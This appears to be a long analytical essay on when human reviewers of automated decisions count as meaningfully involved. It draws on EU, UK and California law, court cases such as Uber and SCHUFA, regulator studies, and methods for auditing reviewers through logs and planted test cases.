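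This helps because it directs attention to what happens after the recruiter clicks "no". If "no" puts the applicant on the interview list, the recruiter's answer can lead to two different outputs. If it only halts the email, the recruiter is a trivial monitor under this account, because stopping does not count as an output. That exclusion suits a route planner better than a rejection, since stopping a rejection is not trivial when the applicant may still have a chance of the job.

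The number of questions can also mislead. A fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is essentially equivalent, computationally, to one question with 2^20 (1,048,576) possible answers. Many recruiters could answer twenty questions, but none could choose from a list that long. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* acknowledges that people do not behave like abstract oracles.

A larger limitation is that the grades describe what the set-up allows the person to do, not what they do. If clicking "no" would have led to an interview, the recruiter who took eleven seconds had a real query to answer, so the account puts them in the same grade as a colleague who spent twenty minutes on the file.

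*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* seems to overlook this when it discusses the SCHUFA case. It argues that the bank's apparent endpoint action was really trivial monitoring, because the person at the bank looked only at the score, which a machine could easily have done. But under the paper's own definitions, a query is real if different answers lead to different outputs, even if a machine could have answered it. The CJEU's reasoning also differed from the paper's, since the court treated the score itself as the decision.

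Even a person with real power to decide can fail. At the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, AI scanners flagged people who might be carrying weapons, and staff then searched them by hand. The staff had the final say, which made this an endpoint action, but two men still allegedly got in with firearms. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* suggests that the staff may have been tired and may have stopped trusting a scanner that kept flagging harmless people.

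It recommends that the law require at least endpoint actions, and ideally involved interaction, because a person who contributes earlier and more often has more chances to notice a problem. But it also argues that this has an unavoidable drawback, because each real query increases the number of things the process might do and so makes it harder to say afterwards whose contribution caused a mistake.

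"Unavoidable" may be too strong. The argument equates predicting what a process will do with explaining what it did, and a complete log of questions and answers leaves only one path to explain. The log cannot show how the recruiter would have answered a different question from the tool, which could matter in dividing up blame, but a rejected applicant mostly wants to know about the path the process took.

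### The reviewers at Uber

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's staff had really taken part in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. The drivers had lost their accounts over suspected fraud and argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

Uber said that its software only produced signals of possible fraud, which a specialist risk team then investigated by hand. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The district court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

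The court of appeal disagreed. Uber had described its procedure but had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. It had not explained well enough what they contributed in these cases, and it also had not spoken to the drivers before deciding. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied. In a companion judgment the same day, it ordered Uber to explain its automated methods for allocating trips and setting fares.

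The two-person rule was not enough to show that Uber's reviewers were really involved. A second reviewer who sees the same fraud signal and knows no more about the driver may sign off without adding any thought to the decision. Hearing from the driver might have given the reviewers information that both they and the software lacked, such as an innocent reason for an odd-looking trip.

Uber lost because it did not show that its reviewers had studied every file, and it was far better placed than the drivers to produce that evidence. The reviewers may have studied them all, and the judgment does not prove that they were careless. In the credit score cases, some German courts put the burden of proof on the claimant instead.

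If the Tuesday applicant brought a similar claim, the company could use its log to prove that the recruiter approved the rejection before nine o'clock. It would still have to explain what the recruiter could have learned from the application in eleven seconds, and why nobody asked about the two missing years.

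## Checking the person's influence in records and experiments

Eleven seconds spent on one file is weak evidence. The recruiter might have read the application earlier in the day or been in a hurry that afternoon. An auditor with a year of the tool's logs can judge better, because habits that are invisible in one file show up across hundreds.

The logs should show how long the reviewer spent on each case, which files they opened, and what share of the system's outputs they changed (the override rate). The auditor also needs to know whether the changes improved the results, which takes more work to find out because somebody has to establish which results were right.

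Some of the evidence lies outside the logs. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, recommends regular external audits. These would also look at the design of the screen, the reviewers' training and whether the workplace encourages people to challenge the system. One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued. Logs might have shown how fast staff worked, but an auditor would have had to ask about the targets.

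### What employers called decision support

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) compares what employers say about their recruitment tools with how managers use them. More than 30 employers spoke to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026.

Most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions. Typically, a tool scored each candidate for "fit", using weights that the recruiter had set for qualities such as adaptability. Hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected people for the next stage by hand. The employers argued that this selection was meaningful human involvement. The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

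The difficulty was mostly with candidates who had low scores. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at these candidates' scores or answers. Employers also could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied.

In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

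Like the loan officer who read 400 files out of 1,000, this manager is meaningfully involved in only some decisions, although the manager could have opened every file. Green candidates have a human in the loop who weighs up their answers. Red candidates have one only in a minimal sense, and amber candidates whose files the manager never reaches have none.

The manager's review also protects the employer from interviewing unsuitable people much better than it protects suitable people from rejection. If the tool wrongly marks someone green, the manager will probably notice when reading the answers, but nobody is likely to find out if it wrongly marks someone red.

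An average review time can hide how little attention some applicants get. Suppose 500 people apply and the tool marks 60 of them green, 140 amber and 300 red. The manager spends five minutes on each green candidate, four minutes on each of 50 amber ones and three seconds on each red one, and never reviews the other 90 amber ones. The total is 515 minutes, or just over a minute per applicant, which would look acceptable in a compliance report. An auditor should break the times down by the tool's recommendation and look at the rejected applicants separately.

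The ICO contrasts its case study with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. It expects employers either to give every candidate at the same stage this kind of attention or to accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards.

The study was not an audit or an investigation, and the ICO gives no figures for "most" or "frequently". This is a guess, but employers who knew they had a problem may have been less willing to talk, in which case practice among employers generally is worse than what the ICO saw.

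Even so, the study is a reason to distrust organisations' own descriptions of their checking. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO also notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that fully automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. That inference looks doubtful now that the ICO has found the label wrong at most of the employers it spoke to.

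### Override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. The system used 24 pieces of information about each person, eight from registration and the rest from an interview. A clerk could accept or refuse the result. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, cites early statistics in which clerks overrode just under 1% of results. Other counts are higher but still below 4%.

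According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each result and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Clerks also had to give a reason only when they disagreed with the system, so agreeing was less work.

In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed, so it would be wrong to conclude that the clerks trusted the tool. Accuracy is also an unlikely explanation, because the labour ministry had adjusted the scoring formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle group and 20% into each of the other two, without testing whether the groups matched people's needs.

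Counting overrides also misses some of the influence staff had. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. An earlier article by the same sociologists, *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), describes how this could happen during the interview. Counsellors had to choose each person's difficulties from a list of set answers, none of which covered homelessness. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if employers' only objection to a homeless person seemed to be the lack of a registered address. If the problem was personal hygiene, she chose an answer about poor job-seeking skills and self-presentation.

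A log would record these cases as results that the counsellor accepted, although the counsellor had helped to produce them. The assistant who has to decide whether eight months of unpaid work counts as experience is in a similar position. To find such influence, an auditor would have to compare what people said in interviews with the answers that staff entered. The influence did not always benefit the jobseeker. One strategy was to put homeless people in the third group whatever their score, and job centres offered that group very little.

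*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, sorts the influences on frontline staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An override rate combines the effects of all four, so if a manager has forbidden overrides, the rate reflects the manager's decision rather than the staff's judgement.

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) explains that police officers enter her answers to a series of questions, and the software gives a score from no risk to extreme risk. The level of protection depends on the score. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers occasionally make discreet checks on women with the lowest scores, while those with the highest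 get an alarm button. Officers can manually raise a score if they think the danger is greater.

The figure usually given for VioGén is that officers accept its score in 95% of cases. The EDPS credits this to an external audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), but the audit had no access to the system's code or data and took the figure from a Spanish study published in 2014. Because the figure is more than a decade old and Spain announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, it should not be quoted as a description of what officers do now.

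Eticas also changes the figure's meaning when restating it, first saying that the score remains unaltered 95% of the time and later that 95% of officers chose not to alter it. An override rate of 5% could mean that every officer changes one score in twenty, or that one officer in twenty changes every score and the others change none. The second pattern would be far more worrying for a woman assigned to an officer who never changes scores, so an auditor should calculate the rate for each reviewer as well as for the whole organisation.

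Eticas concludes that officers delegate their agency to the system. That may be right, especially if officers question the score less when they are busier, as some researchers suggest. But the 95% figure alone is not enough to show that officers are passive, because the careful recruiter who overrode the tool only for misread dates also agreed with it 98% of the time.

### One log, two explanations

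Suppose a reviewer at the hiring company handles 2,000 of the tool's outputs in a month and spends 20 seconds on each, or about 11 hours in total. The reviewer changes 12 of the outputs. An auditor carefully re-examines those 12 applications and finds that the reviewer was right about nine.

The reviewer overrode 12 of the month's 2,000 outputs (0.6%). Nine of the overrides (75%) were right, and the other three turned correct results into mistakes. How well the reviewer did also depends on how many outputs were wrong to begin with. If 200 were wrong, the reviewer missed 191 of them, but if only 12 were wrong, the reviewer missed three.

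| | Tool wrong 200 times | Tool wrong 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Overrides | 12 | 12 |
| Overrides that were right | 9 | 9 |
| Share of the tool's mistakes caught | 4.5% | 75% |
| Wrong results before review | 200 | 12 |
| Wrong results after review | 194 | 6 |

The 11 hours of checking reduced the number of wrong results by 3% in the first column and by half in the second. The company's log and the auditor's check of the overrides can provide only the first three rows, which are the same in both columns. The difference comes from the 1,988 outputs that the reviewer left unchanged.

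The auditor can estimate the missing number by taking a random sample of the tool's original outputs and having someone who has not seen them judge the same applications. If 20 of 200 sampled outputs turn out to be wrong, the tool's error rate is probably between about 6% and 14%. That range rules out the second column, where the rate is 0.6%, and implies that the reviewer caught roughly 3% to 8% of the mistakes.

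This works best for mistakes that can be checked, such as misread dates. Two sensible recruiters may disagree about whether a career gap matters, so a second recruiter's opinion, obtained by an auditor, is not necessarily correct. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers criteria for judgements that have no objectively right answer, and an auditor would need the same criteria.

A high error rate still doesn't explain why the reviewer missed so much. If the tool was wrong 200 times, someone who changed 12 outputs at random would expect to be right in one case, so a reviewer who was right in nine clearly noticed something. The reviewer may have good judgement but rarely use it, or the other 191 files may have contained nothing that would have revealed the mistake, however long anyone looked.

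### Planting cases with known answers

An auditor can tell these explanations apart with a method from security screening. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then shows the screener whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends it to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare, and an auditor can use the same idea to measure how alert they are.

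The auditor could add 80 fictional applications to the next month's 2,000. In 40 of them the tool's output is wrong, and the file contains enough evidence for a careful reader to see why. In the other 40 the output is right, so that a reviewer who simply disagrees with everything doesn't get a perfect score. A reviewer who catches 75% of mistakes should find about 30 of the planted ones, while one who catches 4.5% should find about two. Chance is very unlikely to make two such reviewers' results look alike.

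The planted mistakes can also help explain why a reviewer misses errors. Suppose in 20 of the files the tool has misread a date shown right next to the score, and in the other 20 only the covering letter reveals the problem.

| Caught next to the score (of 20) | Caught in the letter (of 20) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The reviewer approves outputs without looking |
| 18 | 1 | The reviewer looks at the screen but does not read the letters |
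| 18 | 17 | The reviewer reads the files |

The result in the middle row would be unsurprising at 20 seconds a case, and the company could respond by allowing more time or putting the letter on the first screen. In the last row, a low override rate on real applications would mean either that the tool is usually right or that its mistakes can't be detected from the files. The auditor's random sample can help distinguish between these explanations if the people judging it can consult evidence outside the files.

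Planted cases have to resemble the tool's real mistakes. If the cases are much cruder, the reviewer will seem better at catching mistakes than they are. The company must remove the fictional applicants before anyone acts on them, and keep the reviewer's answers out of the data used to retrain the tool. Immediate feedback is useful for training screeners, but an auditor measuring their ordinary habits should withhold it until the test is over.

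A good test score wouldn't settle a dispute about one decision. A recruiter who catches 35 of 40 planted mistakes may still have rushed through a rejected applicant's file. The record of that file remains the best evidence about the rejection, and the test results only make one account of it more believable than another.

If there is time, a company can get better evidence on every case by having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the tool's output. The EDPS notes that some clinicians who use AI to read scans already work this way. If a recruiter writes "interview" and then switches to "reject" after seeing a low score, the company can see the score's influence in the log. This method is of little use if the dashboard has already sorted the applicants by score. A second reviewer can serve a similar purpose, but only if they judge the case without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

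### What experiments add

Experimenters can choose which outputs are wrong, so they don't have to estimate the error rate afterwards. Many of their studies concern automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study of this kind in 2025, which the EDPS summarises. It involved 1,400 professionals and covered hiring and lending. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system and others worked without them. The researchers used two systems, one designed to reduce bias and one not. They also held interviews and workshops. They did not find that participants followed the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. Participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests.

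That result is a reason to be wary of high override rates as well as low ones. If reviewers rejected 30% of the recommendations from each system, an auditor who saw only that figure would think they were exercising independent judgement. They might be, but they would not be filtering out discrimination. The EDPS gives no effect sizes, so its summary doesn't rule out a small preference for the fair system. The result still counts against assuming that reviewers will correct a biased tool simply because they are free to.

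Medical experiments have found that wrong advice can make professionals less accurate. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and even experienced radiologists were affected. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a model. Their choices were significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. An explanation on the recruiter's screen could therefore make the recruiter less likely to notice a mistake, although the EDPS also cites research in which well-designed explanations reduced overreliance.

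In an experiment published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen compared people with the algorithm advising them. Online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Even those who saw the algorithm's estimates did worse than the algorithm alone, and participants were poor at judging their own accuracy or the algorithm's. They weren't judges deciding real cases, so the study is weak evidence about courtrooms. But it suggests that auditors shouldn't rely on reviewers' own accounts of how well they check.

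### Whether overrides improved the results

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied real decisions at the Swedish public employment service. An algorithm there predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work and recommends support programmes for those at the highest risk of long-term unemployment. A caseworker then meets the jobseeker remotely and decides whether to follow the recommendation. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so which caseworker they get is more or less random. Differences in results between caseworkers therefore mostly reflect the caseworkers' decisions rather than differences between the jobseekers they saw.

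The first test was whether support went to those who needed it most. If it did, most of the people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone should have found jobs. Using data from 2022, Rambjer compared this group's employment rate with an estimate of the rate if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. The actual rate was 1.3 percentage points lower, or 2.2% in relative terms. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Departures from its recommendations also reduced employment overall.

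The caseworkers showed some skill at predicting. They had to record a reason for departing from a recommendation, and they did better than chance when they left someone to search alone because that person seemed likely to find work. Rambjer thinks other aims probably explain part of the gap. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects warranted, and caseworkers partly corrected this by giving more places to people born in Sweden. Employment among the Swedish-born then fell, while immigrants' employment stayed the same.

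These caseworkers were humans in the loop by any of the definitions discussed so far, but by Rambjer's measures they made the results slightly worse on average. After establishing that a reviewer has real influence, an auditor still has to find out whether it helps, and for whom. Results are worth examining by reviewer, because an average would hide people like the 20% who did better than the algorithm, whose methods are worth copying.

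The hiring company would find this harder to measure than Rambjer did. If the recruiter overrides a rejection and the applicant gets the job, the company can see how that person performs, but it never learns how a recommended applicant whom the recruiter turned down would have done. Rambjer faced a similar gap, because nobody can observe how a jobseeker on a programme would have managed without it, and relied on the near-random allocation of caseworkers to solve it. A company that wants to know whether its recruiters' overrides improve its hiring could allocate applications to recruiters at random from the start.

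## Working out what follows in law

A nurse asks a lender for €5,000 to replace a car. The lender's own model estimates how likely the nurse is to repay, using salary, rent and existing debts. It misses the pay for weekend shifts at a second hospital, because that money comes from a different employer, and the estimate falls below the lender's cut-off.

The nurse has quite different rights depending on how the lender refuses the loan. The lender's system might send a refusal within seconds. Or a loan officer with authority to approve the loan might read the whole file, notice the weekend pay, consider it too irregular to rely on, and refuse.

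### An automatic refusal under the GDPR

Article 22(1) clearly covers the automatic refusal. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that significantly affects someone.

Because the article describes a "right", it might seem that the nurse has to invoke it. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU treated it as a prohibition in principle, which binds the lender whether or not anyone objects. The lender therefore needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) before it switches the system on:

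- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Most lenders would probably try the contract exception first. It requires automation to be "necessary", a word that the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines read strictly. Under the guidelines, automation is not necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal effectively in a less intrusive way. They give the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without software. A lender that already pays an officer to read 400 files out of 1,000 would find it harder to argue that nobody could read the others. It could reply that borrowers want an answer the same day, and that hiring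 more officers would make small loans unprofitable. Whether those reasons are enough is a matter of judgement, and the EU may soon change the rule on this point.

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, but a nurse who can apply only by ticking the consent box has little choice. The lender could fix this by letting applicants choose a slower route in which an officer decides.

Article 22(4) applies to decisions based on sensitive data. Suppose the model also uses bank statements and has learned that payments to a fertility clinic are associated with missed repayments. Those payments reveal information about the nurse's health. To use them in an automatic refusal, the lender needs either explicit consent to that use or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases, it also needs suitable protective measures.

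If the lender relies on the contract exception or on consent, Article 22(3) lets the nurse, at a minimum, ask for a person to step in, give their side of the case and challenge the refusal. If the lender relies on a law that authorises the decision, the safeguards come from that law.

The lender also has to tell the nurse that it makes automated decisions, and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require this around the time the lender collects the data, and Article 15 requires it again if the nurse asks. The CJEU explained the requirement in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about someone who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The Court thought it could be enough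 to show how far different data would have changed the result. A sentence such as "we would have approved this loan if your income were €350 a month higher" would show the nurse at once that the weekend pay was missing.

### Asking for a person afterwards

Suppose the system refuses the loan on Monday. On Wednesday the nurse asks for human intervention and sends payslips from the second hospital. On Friday an officer reads them and approves the loan.

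Monday's decision was still solely automated. If Friday's review could turn it into a human decision, the nurse would lose the right to a review as soon as the lender granted one, along with the right to an explanation of Monday's decision. The lender also needed an exception on Monday. If it had none, Friday's approval reduces the harm but doesn't make the earlier refusal lawful.

Friday's decision is separate, and the officer is a human in the loop for it. If the officer confirms the refusal, the nurse's next step would be a complaint to the regulator or a claim in court, because Article 22 does not provide another review of a decision that a person has properly made.

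The Working Party expects a reviewer under Article 22(3) to consider anything new that the person sends in. An officer who confirms the lender's refusal without opening the nurse's payslips has not provided the intervention the nurse asked for. Arguably, both the refusal and its confirmation would then be solely automated decisions.

### The officer's refusal under the GDPR

If the officer reads the file before the refusal goes out, Article 22 doesn't apply. The lender needs no exception and doesn't have to offer a review. It probably doesn't have to explain the model's logic either, although Articles 13 to 15 require that explanation "at least" for decisions under Article 22, which leaves some room to argue that other decisions require it too.

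Much of the GDPR applies regardless:

| | Automatic refusal | Officer's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Lender needs an Article 22 exception | Yes | No |
| Rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest | Yes, under Article 22(3) or the law that authorises the decision | Not under Article 22 |
| Meaningful information about the logic | Yes | Probably not |
| Lawful basis, fairness and accuracy | Yes | Yes |
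| Access to personal data and correction of errors | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment for extensive profiling behind significant decisions | Yes | Yes |

In either case, the nurse can therefore ask for a copy of the data, see that the lender recorded only one salary, and have the record corrected. But the right to correction doesn't include a right to a new decision, so if an officer refused the loan, the lender could correct the income and still let the refusal stand.

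The GDPR's drafters left the word "solely" out of the rule on impact assessments. Article 35(3)(a) requires an organisation to assess the risks in advance if it systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. The Working Party concluded from this omission that the duty also covers decisions in which a person takes part, so the lender must still do the assessment if it adds an officer.

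For loans, the EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 goes further. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a borrower can ask for an explanation, state their own view and request a review whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The nurse would have those rights against the officer's refusal too, because the officer used the model's estimate. The directive gives job applicants no similar rights, so the applicant's rights over the Tuesday rejection still depend on whether the recruiter's involvement was real.

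### The UK since February 2026

Suppose the nurse lives in Leeds and asks for a similar sum. The UK's Articles 22A to 22D reverse the default, so the lender may refuse the loan automatically without proving that automation is necessary or asking for consent, as long as it uses no sensitive data and has a lawful basis for processing. That basis can be ordinary legitimate interests, but not the new "recognised legitimate interests", which the same Act created for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

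As safeguards, Article 22C requires the lender to give the nurse information about the decision and to enable the nurse to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This goes a little beyond the EU text, in which Article 22(3) does not itself apply to decisions that a law authorises.

The fertility clinic payments would put the lender under the stricter rules of Article 22B, which cover significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data. The lender would then need the nurse's explicit consent. Without it, the lender would have to show that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and also that the processing serves a substantial public interest. A lender that only found the payments useful for prediction would struggle to show that. Its simplest course is to remove the payments from the model and check whether other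 data reveals the same thing.

If the officer reads the file and makes the decision, neither the safeguards nor the stricter rules apply. How much this helps the lender depends on the jurisdiction. In the EU, the lender doesn't have to find an exception or provide safeguards. In the UK, for ordinary data, it avoids only the duty to provide safeguards. With sensitive data, the officer's involvement can make the difference between a lawful and an unlawful refusal, so this is when a lender has most reason to exaggerate what its officer did.

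Under Article 22D, ministers can declare what counts as meaningful involvement. If they decided that reading only the score and a one-page summary of each file was enough, the nurse could lose the safeguards even though the officer worked exactly as before. Ministers can also specify which effects count as significant, and can add to the safeguards. These powers could be useful against lenders who stretch the definition, but a government keen to reduce costs for business could use them to reduce protection.

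### California from January 2027

California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but the part about automated decisions has a later deadline. A business that already uses the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027, and one that starts after that date must comply from its first use.

The list of significant decisions includes decisions to provide or deny lending services. But the nurse would probably get little from these rules, because they are based on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers. That includes most of what a lender holds about household borrowing. A self-employed plumber who wants to borrow money for a work van is a better example, since the federal law protects only people who borrow for personal or family purposes.

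If the lender's system refuses the plumber without human involvement, the lender has three duties. Before using the technology, it must give notice of what the technology is for and how it works. It must let the plumber opt out, in which case it has to decide another way. If the plumber asks afterwards, it must explain the system's logic and how the system reached this result.

California lets a business such as the lender skip the opt-out before a decision if it offers an appeal afterward to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. As under the GDPR, the appeal doesn't change the fact that the original refusal was automated, and the duties to give notice and explain still apply.

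If an officer's review before the refusal meets California's test for human involvement, the regulations do not treat the software as automated decision-making technology. The plumber then has no right to the notice, the opt-out or the explanation. The lender may not have to assess the risks either, because California requires that only if the lender uses such technology or meets another trigger, such as processing sensitive information. The GDPR requires an impact assessment whether or not an officer is involved, so an officer's involvement removes more protections in California than in Europe.

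Federal law partly fills the gap for loans. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant has to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whether a person or a model produced those reasons. A rejected tenant or job applicant can't rely on that Act.

### What a token reviewer costs

Adding a person can thus take rights away from the borrower. This is reasonable if the person does the job. An officer who reads the nurse's file before the refusal provides much of what a later review would, even for borrowers who would never have asked for one. But this doesn't fully replace a review, because the officer may not have heard the nurse explain that the weekend shifts have been regular for six years, and the nurse may still not know how the model reached its estimate.

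The incentive becomes a problem when the person does very little. The lender that automatically refuses 600 of its 1,000 applicants could handle those refusals in three ways. Suppose a proper reading takes 20 minutes, a token approval takes ten seconds, and 5% of refused applicants ask for a review if the lender offers one.

| What the lender does | Officer's time | What the 600 borrowers get |
|---|---|---|
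| The officer reads every file before a refusal | 200 hours | A real chance that someone notices a mistake, but few special rights |
| The system refuses, and the officer reviews the 30 cases in which someone asks | 10 hours | Notice, an explanation and a review on request |
| The officer clicks through all 600 files | 1 hour 40 minutes | Neither a real reader nor the rights, if nobody challenges the arrangement |

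The token review is the cheapest option and leaves the borrowers worst off. They would be better off if the lender admitted that a machine had refused them. Laux and Ruschemeier warn about this arrangement, which benefits the lender under the "solely" test as long as the regulator doesn't find out.

In its work on recruitment, the ICO says an employer must either meaningfully involve someone in every decision or apply the safeguards. An employer whose staff only click through the files must therefore still apply them. The Working Party takes the same position for the EU in its guidelines.

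This seems correct as a statement of the law, but it has two weaknesses in practice. The people affected can rarely tell whether a person really made the decision, and those who have lost little are unlikely to sue. If the lender believes, or pretends to believe, that its officer made the decision, it won't send the notice that would tell the nurse about the right to a review. It could send a letter saying that "our lending team has considered your application" whether the officer spent 20 minutes reading or ten seconds clicking. The Uber drivers did get a court to examine what the reviewers had done, but they had lost their livelihoods and had good reason to sue. Someone refused a €5,000 loan is more likely to try another lender.

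The other weakness is that the ICO's two options involve very different amounts of work. With token review ruled out, reviewing on request takes 10 hours and reading everything takes 200. In the UK, where a lender using ordinary data needs no exception, a strict test for meaningful involvement may therefore lead to more openly automated refusals rather than more careful reading. That might still be better than pretending to review them. But if 30 of the 600 refusals are mistakes, and people with good grounds are no more likely than others to ask for a review, the officer will see only one or two of the mistakes. People with good grounds probably do ask more often, but only if the explanation is clear enough for them to realise that something went wrong.

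In the EU, the same strictness could push lenders to read the files, because a lender that cannot show necessity or valid consent may not automate the decision and just offer reviews. This is an advantage of the EU rule, although it also gives lenders there a stronger reason to pretend that someone has read the files.

A lender can reduce the problem by offering explanations and reviews to everyone it turns down. In this example, the officer properly considered and refused another 80 applicants. At the same 5% rate, including them would add four requests, or 80 minutes of work, preferably done by a different officer. Nobody's rights would then depend on an argument about how carefully an officer had read a file. The extra work would be much greater at a company where people make most of the decisions, but the Consumer Credit Directive already requires something like this of consumer lenders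 that use automated assessments.

### What the EU may change

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the wording. The new Article 22(1) would replace the right not to be subject to certain decisions with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only under one of the three exceptions.

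The change from a right to a conditional permission may matter less than it seems, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions, and "may … only where" describes one too. The more important change is in the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under the accompanying recital, a lender may automate a decision even though a human could have made it.

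This would largely remove the difficulty for the lender that employs an officer. The nurse could no longer argue that, because the officer could have read the file, the lender did not need to automate the refusal. Under the recital, organisations should still choose the less intrusive option when several equally effective automated solutions exist, but the officer is not an automated solution.

The Commission's text also seems to contain a drafting error. It replaces paragraphs 1 and 2 with a single paragraph, but the existing paragraph 3 ties the safeguards to the exceptions "in paragraph 2". Probably nobody intended to abolish the right to human intervention this way, and a court would presumably still apply the safeguards.

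The EDPB and the EDPS gave a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. White describes their objections to another part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data. On 20 February, the Council, which represents the member states, circulated its first compromise draft. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the draft appeared to have removed the changes to "the architecture of Article 22". In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed the removal of what it saw as a proposal to weaken one of the GDPR's key safeguards.

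The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, brought back a rewritten Article 22. It restores the form of a right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision and keeps the three exceptions. It also restates the safeguards and the limit on sensitive data, and corrects the paragraph references. A June draft (Council of the European Union, 2026) still has a recital under which a decision may be automated even if a human could make it. Member states thus returned to wording that protects the nurse in form, but the recital still favours the lender on necessity.

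Ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October but agreed on a revised text two weeks later, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. White's summary of the position covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but doesn't mention Article 22. The June recital is therefore only a guide to what the member states finally agreed on automated decisions. A lender whose plans depend on the wording should check the agreed text in document 14756/26.

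The European Parliament may want something different. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). That report is not Parliament's position. Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments to the file. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and it can't start negotiating with the Council until it has.

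None of the published Article 22 drafts defines "solely" or changes who counts as taking part in a decision, so an officer who reads the nurse's file before the refusal would still take the case outside the article. But if the easier contract exception survives, lenders in the EU will have less reason to pay a token reviewer, because they could openly automate most refusals and provide the safeguards, much as lenders in the UK already can.

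## Writing the rule and covering designers and trainers

Crootof and colleagues argue against their own definition almost immediately after giving it, mainly because it draws attention to one person and away from everyone else who shapes the outcome. A self-driving car still depends on insurers who judge it safer than a human driver, employers who tell their staff to use it, officials who decide where the bike lanes go, and inspectors who study its crashes.

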